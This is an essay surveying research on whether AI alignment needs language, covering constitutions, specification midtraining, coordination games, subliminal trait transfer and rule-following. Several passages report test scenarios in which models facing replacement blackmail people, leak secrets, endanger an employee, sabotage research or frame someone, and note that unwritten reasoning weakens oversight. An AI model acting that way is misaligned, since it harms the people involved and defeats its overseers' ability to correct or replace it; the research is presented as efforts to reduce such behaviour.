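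Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences*, takes half of its principles from annotators' reasons and half from general statements of this kind. Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the resulting ten-principle constitution next to one derived from choices alone. Forty-one personally preferred the new one, and 43 thought it had the better moral grounding, while two thought the other did. But only the new constitution used the annotators' reasons and the general statements, so the survey doesn't show how much the reasons alone helped. When another 50 people rated the principles one by one, they hardly favoured either set, and on fairness they slightly preferred the principles derived from choices alone.

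Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each constitution, and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The copy trained on the constitution derived from choices made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its replies, compared with 11 per cent for the copy trained on the new constitution. The two copies scored almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The general statements most likely made the difference, because they covered dangers that had hardly come up in the annotators' comparisons.

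### Cheese and its explanations

Developers now write specifications that are much longer than these lists. These written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Claude's constitution, describe in ordinary prose how an AI system should behave and often why. The standard way to train a model on such a document is to fine-tune it (train it further) on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. The model has to infer the principles behind the behavior from these examples.

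In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's general training on text and the usual fine-tuning. In this stage, they train the model on a varied set of artificial documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it.

The researchers first tested this on tastes in cheese. They wrote one specification that explained certain tastes by a preference for affordable things, and another that explained the same tastes by a preference for American things. They turned each specification into a set of documents and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on conversations in which an assistant expressed these tastes, for instance by preferring cream cheese to Brie.

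The two copies generalized differently from the same cheese examples. The one trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, which the fine-tuning had never mentioned. The one trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random starting points. As a control, they trained other copies on the documents and some general instruction-following, but not on the cheese examples. These copies showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples had some effect too.

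The same method also reduced more serious misbehaviour. Li and colleagues had models act as a company's email agent that discovers it may soon be replaced and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training conversations were much simpler than this test. Each had one question and one answer, and none involved using tools or working through long emails. After training on both the documents and the conversations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in the model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. After training on the conversations alone, even when these included written-out reasoning, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

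Enough examples could partly make up for the missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that hadn't seen the documents needed roughly 10 to 60 times as much conversation data to match those that had, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. That range overstates the saving, because it doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With the largest amounts of data, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero harmful actions when trained only on conversations that included reasoning. Training on examples alone therefore seems less efficient rather than limited in what it can teach, although this part of the study used only one training run for each setting.

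The content of the specification also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split them into many narrower rules. Both longer versions led to less misbehaviour than the bare list. Models trained on the bare list sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations reduced this kind of reasoning from 20 to 2 per cent, and the extra rules reduced it to 12 per cent.

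### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues came to a similar view at Anthropic while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its behaviour over three temptations: blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research and framing a person for a crime. They first tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this helped less than they had expected.

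They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant still resisted but also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. To get these, they gave the model extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. A third kind of transcript was further from the tests. In these, a person asks for advice about a dilemma of their own, where they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The results were as follows:

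| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant does the right thing in all of the transcripts about temptations, whether or not it gives reasons, so its actions can't explain why misbehaviour fell to 15 per cent in one case and 3 per cent in the other. The number of examples can't explain the difference either, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut these datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

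Training on the advice had the same effect as training on the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice included no examples of an AI facing a temptation of its own. It also helped more than training on the test-like temptations in a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

Claude first drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misaligned behaviour rose to 19 per cent. This shows that 3 million tokens of ordinary advice wouldn't have been enough. It doesn't show that the reasons alone reduced misaligned behaviour, because rewriting can also improve the advice itself.

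Like Li and colleagues, they also tried training models on documents. Training on a large collection of texts about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a separate test. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. They helped partly because a narrator can describe a character's thoughts as well as the actions that a demonstration would show.

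Presenting the same facts as a document also taught the model more about the constitution than presenting them as a question and answer. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models usually learn facts from documents, and that invented conversations may teach them that an assistant is supposed to make things up. After training on the documents, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

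### Explanation, example and the absence of language

These experiments support a version of LaCroix's view. Explaining the reasons for a goal can change how a learner applies it in situations the examples never covered. It can also do so with much less text, which is a large advantage for a principal with limited time.

But the experiments compare explanations with examples, and both consist of text. The assistant that silently resists temptation and the one that prefers cream cheese both do so in English sentences. Without the documents about affordability, a language model is still learning from conversations. The gap between 15 and 3 per cent therefore measures how much it helps to put reasons into the text. It doesn't show what would happen without language, because all the models had it.

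The cheese experiment also used deliberately ambiguous examples. Its fine-tuning data were only about cheese, so they couldn't distinguish a taste for cheap things from a taste for American ones. A few conversations about expensive American cars and cheap French bicycles might have shown which taste was intended, without any explanation. The documents were sufficient to resolve the ambiguity, but the experiment didn't test whether they were necessary.

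A better test of the necessity claim would keep the principle fixed and vary only how the learner receives it. For example, researchers could train robots that have never processed text to prefer cheap materials. One group would get comparisons chosen to rule out other principles, another would get the principle in a formal code, and a third would learn enough English to read it. If the first group stopped improving well below the level of the other two, this would be evidence that some structured channel is necessary. If the group with the formal code also did worse than the group with English, it would be evidence that natural language in particular is necessary. Experiments in which one language model passes traits to another through sequences of numbers are a little closer to this test, but those models have also learned from text.

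Even the best results may not amount to robust alignment. A 1 per cent rate of misbehaviour in such situations is far too high if each failure means blackmail or a person in danger. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero for the later Claude Opus 4.5, which they trained with these methods among others, but they caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't examine.

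Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since training on reasons can generalise much better than training on examples alone and still not generalise well enough.

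Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained models to give good reasons in the text that users see. If more of a model's reasoning goes unwritten, its stated reasons become weaker evidence of why it acts as it does. Developers would then have to look inside the model to find out whether the written principles affected its unwritten reasoning.

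## Agents that share surroundings, conventions or weights

Demonstrations, comparisons and written principles all take some effort from the principal. But two agents can also end up pursuing the same thing without either sending the other a message. For example, a sitter may notice that the shoes by the door are in pairs and keep them that way, two strangers may both drive on the left, or two robots may run the same software.

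### What a room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from a common problem, which is that instructions leave things out. Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door will break the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't mind breaking it.

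The robot works this out by simulating the past. For each reward function θ that Alice might have, it considers everything she could have done before it arrived, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that would have left the room in its present state, *s*<sub>0</sub>:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, taking into account how plausible each θ was beforehand.

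Suppose the quickest way through the owner's hall goes past a vase. A careless owner would knock it over on half their crossings, and a careful one on one crossing in 20. If both kinds of owner seem equally likely at first, an intact vase after one crossing makes it 66 per cent likely that the owner is careful. If the vase is still intact, the probability rises to 96 per cent after five crossings and 99.8 per cent after ten.

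So the robot has to assume something about how long the person has been there, and it has to know how the room works. If vases mended themselves, or a housekeeper replaced them every morning, an intact vase would be no evidence of what the person wants. Shah and colleagues gave their robot a complete model of the room and a list of features the person might care about, such as the number of broken vases. They also assumed that the person usually chose better actions over worse ones. They describe these assumptions as unrealistic, but the robot couldn't have inferred much from a single snapshot of the room without them.

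In small simulated worlds, the robot went around the vase. It could also discover tasks. In one test it had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and started picking apples. In another, it saw a toy train running and one of two batteries gone, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and brought the other battery to the train. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because using up a battery looks much the same as getting rid of it.

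The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because it would then have survived whether or not she cared about it. If the robot thought Alice had been there much longer than she had, it wrongly concluded that she didn't want apples much, because she had collected only two. Shah and colleagues also point out that the robot wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there.

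Surroundings are therefore most informative about what people maintain without thinking to mention it, like the blocks that hardly anyone said should go inside the box. They are much less informative about what the owner would like to change. A sitter who treats the house as a record of the owner's wishes will preserve wallpaper that the owner hates but can't afford to replace. In all of these tests except the one with the apples, the robot also had a stated goal, so the room only filled in what the statement left out.

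### Conventions and focal points

Sometimes two parties already want the same outcome, and each only needs to know what the other will do. If the owner and the sitter lose each other in a crowded market without their phones, they both want to meet and neither cares where. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to find a friend they had lost in New York, and many picked Grand Central Station. A choice that stands out in this way is called a focal point. If people keep making the same choice, it can become a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) says that David Lewis understood a convention as a "self-sustaining regularity" that resolves a coordination problem. Driving on the left, for example, sustains itself because nobody gains by being the only one to drive on the right.

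LaCroix writes that aligning values is in a sense a type of coordination problem, so conventions are a natural place to look for alignment without messages. They supply information that an agent would otherwise have to send. But several conventions may be equally good, and two agents who have never met may have picked different ones. AI researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and if they pull the same one, they win 1 point. The levers have no labels, so the strangers can only pick at random, and they win an average of 0.1 points. Now suppose one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. The other nine are still worth the full point, but nothing distinguishes them from each other, so two players who both choose among those nine will match one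 time in nine and win an average of 0.11 points. If both choose the lever worth less, they win 0.9 points every time.

Programs usually learn games like this through self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. A program trained this way settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 in practice, then fails with a partner that has settled on another. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, looks for the strategy that does best when the partner's version of the game has its interchangeable parts shuffled:

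$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, *J* is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. "Always pull the third lever" scores only 0.11 by this measure, since the partner's third lever could be any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has no twin to confuse it with, so choosing it scores 0.9.

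Hu and colleagues also tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, and have to rely on a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. In some versions, they gave the program an extra task of predicting which cards it could play:

| Training method | With the partner it trained with | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
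| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play program hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When 20 members of a board game club played with the programs, they averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play one.

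Agents can thus coordinate with strangers by avoiding arbitrary conventions, and the ones that did so here had no natural language. But Hu and colleagues' proof that other-play is the best method assumes that both partners were trained with it, and they frame the problem as which training method independent designers should agree on. The designers would presumably reach that agreement by talking to each other.

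### Strangers who have read the same books

Schelling's focal points depend on names and associations, which Hu and colleagues' levers deliberately lack. Language models have plenty of both. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps them coordinate in a version of the signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal. The pair wins 10 points if the guess is right and loses 10 if it's wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, so a pair with no agreement can expect to average zero. But the first player can also give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the partner see the animal, which guarantees a net 5.

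Strangers should remove the wall, but the models often didn't, and they scored well below 5 with partners from other companies. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that there was no real reason to prefer either convention but still used "on means cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 considered "on means dog" the natural convention. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order. This doesn't help if only one of them reads the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

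Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short written advice against relying on arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall, which their separate reasoning alone had not led them to do. However, the advice made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Newer models need less help to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write and test a program for a cooperative game, without access to anyone else's program. The best programs beat every earlier method tested on Overcooked V2, where two cooks share a kitchen, and on the card game Yokai. In one kitchen where partners have to establish a convention during play, programs trained by ordinary self-play scored an average of −30 with separately trained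 partners, while those written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218. In a version of Yokai that tests memory, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 6.5, compared with 5.7 for people in a small sample of games. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

These programs coordinated without exchanging messages in language, but the models that wrote them were given the rules in English and trained on much of the same human text. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared background may help. Remembered solutions can't fully explain the coordination, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens and still outperformed every earlier method in them. The results are good evidence that agents with a lot in common don't need to talk before they cooperate, though they give little evidence that agents could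 come to have that much in common without language.

Hanabi gives some idea of what a written agreement adds. Keen human players and a program called Will-Hanabi follow published conventions about what each hint means. Paired with Will-Hanabi, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points when they had only the rules of the game and 20.25 when they also had a description of the conventions. Will-Hanabi averages 21.05 with a copy of itself. The models could already recall most of these conventions when Chirra and colleagues quizzed them, so the description may have helped partly by establishing which conventions to use.

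### Identical copies

In all these games, the rules give the players a common goal. Two copies of one program can instead share a goal because they are copies, like the robot without language that hands a job to its exact copy. Suppose the first robot spent years learning how the owner's house should run, then engineers copied its software and memories, and now it leaves the work in the cellar to the copy.

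The two robots have the same values and neither lacks information. According to LaCroix's table, no problem arises in that case, so the argument from missing information implies that they don't need to communicate. This contradicts the necessity claim, which implies that they can't be robustly aligned unless they can communicate in language.

Copying an agent doesn't always produce alignment. Two robots with identical software have incompatible goals if each wants the only charging dock for itself. To be aligned, the copies need goals about the house rather than about themselves. They also start to differ as soon as they begin work, because one may see a burst pipe that the other doesn't. They then need a way to share facts, but the first robot could send a recording from its camera instead of describing the pipe in language.

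Copies can also coordinate badly. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner in the game with the light was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Instead it nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried almost no information. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to make the same choice, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to do different things. The willingness to cooperate may also depend on the model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar they were to their partner had very different effects on different models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

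A defender of the necessity claim will probably say that it doesn't apply to copies. LaCroix describes the alignment problem as one of how agents "can align their values", which suggests that the agents start out different and have to do something to become aligned. On this reading, the robots in the cellar don't count because they are already aligned.

That restriction is sensible, but it changes the claim. LaCroix's wording covers any two actors and states a condition for *being* aligned, while the restricted claim is about *becoming* aligned. It must therefore account for cases where engineers erase a badly behaved robot's software and install a copy of a well-behaved robot's. The machine becomes aligned without anyone telling it anything. LaCroix could answer that the engineers replaced the agent instead of aligning it, which is plausible when they erase everything. But ordinary training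 also overwrites a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a little at a time. It's hard to see where in that process one agent would end and another begin.

The restriction matters much less when one of the agents is a person. Nobody can copy an owner's values into a robot, so the owner and the robot will always start out different. Copies of a robot with the wrong goals may agree with one another perfectly, so copying a robot helps its owner only if the original was already aligned with them.

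### Traits hidden in numbers

Language models can also share traits in a way that falls between copying a whole model and talking to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often says the cat.

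The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a particular vector to its internal activity. That vector slightly changes which numbers the model produces, and a student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires a similar vector. A network with a different internal organisation wouldn't acquire that vector from the numbers. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, the Qwen model showed the preference in 1.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

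Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues think it is largely a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They varied the addition's rank, which limits how complicated it can be, and found that traits passed on best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they retrained the whole network. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when those instructions were left blank. Before training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

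Other work suggests that the effect isn't confined to such narrow conditions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a report of transfer between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, which a judge model with a hidden trait had scored, and it still acquired the trait. Nief and colleagues also tested only models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there.

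This channel matters to the necessity claim only if a principal could use it to convey a detailed goal of their choosing. It may be able to carry more than the cat example suggests. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher first learned to imitate a small random neural network with 420 adjustable numbers, and some of this ability then passed to a student through unrelated data. A random network has no pattern that a short description could capture, so what the student learned would be very tedious to put into words.

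A bigger problem is that the transfer is imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a preference for one tends to spill over into similar ones. Sometimes another colour gained more than the teacher's favourite. If an owner's wishes about the cat's insulin spread to similar medicines in this way, the result could be worse than no transfer.

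It's also unclear whether the student acquires a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in earlier studies liked the thing in question, so those studies can't show whether the student picked up the liking or only the idea. A student that mentions owls more often may think of them more readily without liking them more.

The teacher must also get its goal from somewhere, and in the experiments with animals and colours, researchers gave it one in an English sentence. They could have trained it another way, as they did with the random network, but then most of the alignment would come from that training. The numbers transmit the trait only between closely related models, and anyone who has the teacher's weights could pass on its goals more exactly by copying the weights.

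## What words leave open

LaCroix's main complaint about learning from behaviour is that too many goals fit the same behaviour. In a footnote to the 2024 article, LaCroix calls this "effectively identical" to the rule-following problem, which Ludwig Wittgenstein raised in 1953 and Saul Kripke made famous in a 1982 book. The comparison is risky for a defender of language, because Kripke's problem is about what people mean by their words.

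### Plus and quus

Suppose the owner has done many sums, but never one with a number as large as 57. The owner now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who insists that the answer should be 5, because the owner has always used "plus" for a different operation called "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

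Every sum the owner has ever done fits both operations. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions what makes it true that the owner meant adding.

The natural reply is that the owner learned a general rule and not just a list of examples, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too. Suppose the rule for adding two numbers is to make a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. Perhaps by "count" the owner meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that a heap made from two others always comes to 5 if either of them had 57 or more marbles. If the owner explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) makes the general point that an instruction is just as open to a deviant reading as the expression it was meant to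 explain.

A perverse sitter could do the same with "water the ferns twice a week" by stopping when the clocks go forward and claiming that "twice a week" always meant this. The owner could add "and carry on in the same way after the clocks change", but the sitter may interpret "the same way" unusually too.

Kripke's problem is more basic than the underdetermination of rewards. A robot that watches the owner doesn't know what the owner wants, but there is presumably a fact about it to know. Kripke's sceptic grants the owner perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, and argues that none of these facts determines that the owner means plus. The Stanford entry quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who observes that such arguments work against anything with content, mental or not. They would therefore apply to a device that reads the owner's thoughts.

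So if the two problems are identical, ambiguity is no reason to prefer words to behaviour. LaCroix would do better to claim that both are ambiguous in principle but words are less ambiguous in practice.

### Why nobody quadds

Kripke, arguing on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that no fact about a person settles what they mean. He holds that we can still say someone means addition by "plus" if their answers to addition problems agree with ours in enough cases. In one example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. The transaction works because both are inclined to use "five", "red" and "apple" in the same way. According to Kripke, this shared practice is the only justification we have for saying that they mean the same thing, and it is sufficient.

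Simon Blackburn objected that communities are finite too. All the sums that people will ever do also fit a function that gives 5 for numbers too large for anyone to add. A community can no more check its answers independently than one person can, because whatever seems right to everyone will count as right.

Other philosophers try to explain what a person means by their dispositions, that is, by how they would respond if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with this. People have no disposition to add numbers too large for their brains to handle. On this view, someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, is right given what they mean by "plus". And how someone would answer is different from how they should answer. Blackburn replied to the first problem that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody can take it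 there. Boghossian answered that the glass could stay the same there, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers.

*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* combines the two approaches. It accepts the sceptic's conclusion that nothing sets a standard of correctness for our words, and proposes treating meaning as agreement in dispositions. People can then still communicate, because they can be inclined to respond alike without such a standard.

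A principal doesn't need to settle this debate, because on either reply an instruction works only if the speaker and the listener are already inclined to continue in the same way. People get this basic common ground from having similar brains and from years of correction as children. Demonstrations rely on it too. A sitter who has seen the owner water the ferns on three Mondays will naturally water them on the fourth.

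This complicates LaCroix's view that agents with less common ground need richer language. They may need to say more, but they also have less reason to trust that they will be understood, as in the experiment that hid colours and shapes from the teachers. The makers of a superintelligence that shares very little with people might badly need language but be unable to rely on it.

### Contracts with gaps

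House sitters face situations that the owner's instructions don't settle. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every circumstance that matters. If 20 yes-or-no circumstances affect how the house should run, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. A contract with a separate clause for each would take about 12 days to read at one clause per second. General clauses can make it much shorter, but the owner can't write even a general clause about something they never thought of.

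In their paper on incomplete contracting, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, knowing that employers dislike breakages and that the law or ordinary custom would treat reasonable care as part of the job.

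Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that human contracts work because laws, customs and shared expectations supply terms that nobody wrote down. They want AI researchers to build systems that can fill gaps from the same sources. Some of these sources, such as statutes and court judgments, are in language. But people also learn customs by watching what others do and what annoys them. In Shah and colleagues' simulation, the robot inferred that it shouldn't break the vase just by noticing that it was still intact.

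### Written specifications for AI models

The specifications that companies write for their language models are also incomplete. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested them by generating requests that set one reasonable principle against another. In more than 70,000 cases, responses from 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI differed significantly. Some variation is expected because the companies want different things from their models, but strong disagreement also predicted problems in the specifications, including principles that contradicted each other or could be interpreted in several ways.

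An owner's note to a sitter can contain both conflicting instructions and vague words. On a cold evening with visitors, the sitter can't both "keep the heating low" and "make my guests comfortable". Even without the first instruction, the sitter would have to decide what counts as comfortable.

Also in 2025, Luxi He and colleagues compared rules for AI with statutes. Judges can read the same law differently, but appeals and conventions of interpretation limit how far they diverge. They found no comparable safeguards in the usual methods of training AI. Using 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers tried rewriting rules that interpreters disagreed about and giving the interpreters guidance on how to read the rules. Both made the interpreters' judgements more consistent, but interpreters can agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject.

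Giving a model the reasons for its rules can help with this, though the model can misread the reasons too. In the 2026 *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments, giving reasons made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to excuse harmful actions.

### What people don't bother to say

In October 2026, Xu and Wu measured how much people leave out of instructions. They showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write what they would tell another person to do, which produced 750 instructions. Xu and Wu divided each task into *K* separate movements. Each movement has three parts, namely an action, an object and a destination, so the share of the task that an instruction covers is

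$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of parts mentioned}}{3K}$$

Suppose the task is to put a banana and an apple in a bowl. This has two movements and six parts. "Put the fruit in the bowl" covers all six, but the listener has to look around to find out what "the fruit" refers to, so it names only four of them directly. It also describes the two movements as one. The averages changed as follows with the length of the task:

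| | One movement | Three or more movements |
|---|---|---|
| **Words in the instruction** | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| **Share of parts mentioned** | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| **Share of parts named directly** | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| **Share of movements described separately** | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People took some care with these instructions. They tended to list the steps when a task had no obvious pattern. When it had one, they gave a rule or a purpose, such as sorting the objects by colour, from which another person could have worked out the rest.

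Robots were worse at this. Xu and Wu tested three robot models on 120 tasks, varying the instructions while keeping the tasks the same. These are the success rates of the best one, when the instruction dealt with each movement separately:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| Describes objects and places in ways that depend on the scene | 35.2% |
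| Gives the desired result instead of the action | 33.5% |
| Leaves out the objects or places | 26.9% |
| Gives only the purpose | 22.8% |

The robot's performance fell slightly when it had to look around to see what a phrase referred to, and much more when it had to work out what the person was trying to achieve. But it also failed most of the time when the instruction left nothing out. For another model, giving complete instructions one movement at a time, instead of all together, raised success from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent. This added no information about the goal, so some of these failures were problems of execution that a better description of the goal would not fix.

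### What people can't say

People leave some things out because they can't put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

The owner's front door might have an old lock that opens only if you pull the door towards you and lift the handle slightly while turning the key. The owner can write this down, but how hard to pull depends on the weather, and the owner judges it by feeling when the bolt comes loose. The sitter can learn this in a minute if they open the door together, with the sitter's hand on the key. The note is still useful, because it tells the sitter what to pay attention to.

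Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *ALLOY*, tested whether people find it easier to show a web agent (a program that uses a browser on someone's behalf) how they like things done. Each of their 12 participants did three tasks: writing social media posts about a trip, planning a weekend away and collecting news about visa rules. They demonstrated one task in the browser, described another in a prompt, and built a sequence of written steps by hand for the third. These are the numbers who were satisfied with the agent's first attempt:

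| | Demonstration | Prompt | Steps built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social media posts** | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Weekend away** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Visa news** | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Total** | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Demonstrations beat prompts only for the posts, where people had to adapt their tone to different audiences. We might expect tacit knowledge to matter there, but with four people in each group the difference could easily be chance. The written steps did best overall, so the prompts' weakness may have come more from lumping everything together than from using words. On the two harder tasks, participants found demonstrating less demanding, rating its cognitive demand at 1.75 out of 7, compared with 3.50 for prompting.

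Participants then typed a short instruction to adapt their demonstrated task to a similar one, such as one with a different destination. All 12 succeeded within two attempts. The demonstration had already conveyed how they liked to do the task, so they only had to specify what was different. But the agent relied on language models to interpret the demonstrations, so the study can't show how well demonstrations would work for a learner without language.

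### Sorting the world the same way

Suppose the owner tells the sitter to ring the vet if the cat is ill. The sitter knows what a vet is and wants the cat to be well, but can't tell an ill cat from a sleepy one. If the cat lies still on 100 evenings and is ill on five of them, the sitter can ring the vet on all 100 or on none, but can't pick out the right five, however much they care about the cat.

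In 2023, Sunayana Rane, Mark Ho and colleagues argued that concept alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment. Two agents have to represent a situation in sufficiently similar ways before one can adopt the other's values about it. We can see why if φ stands for the features of a situation that the sitter notices and *w* for how much the sitter cares about each one:

$$\varphi(\text{asleep}) = \varphi(\text{ill}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \cdot \varphi(\text{asleep}) = w \cdot \varphi(\text{ill})$$

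The two evenings get the same score whatever the sitter cares about, so the owner has to change φ before any instruction about illness can work.

Language can help with that. The owner might explain that an ill cat hides, stops eating and has pale gums. If the sitter can't recognise pale gums, the owner has to explain those as well. Definitions have to end somewhere, usually with someone pointing to an example. A few photographs of the cat on its bad days might teach the sitter more quickly than a definition.

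Rane and colleagues made their argument about inverse reinforcement learning, so learning from behaviour has the same requirement. They showed that a learner that ignores differences in concepts can systematically infer the wrong values, and that it does better if it infers the person's concepts and values together. If the owner walks past a puddle of cat sick, a sitter who assumes the owner saw it will conclude that the owner doesn't mind. The problem therefore isn't specific to language, but using language doesn't avoid it.

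### Questions, corrections and reasons

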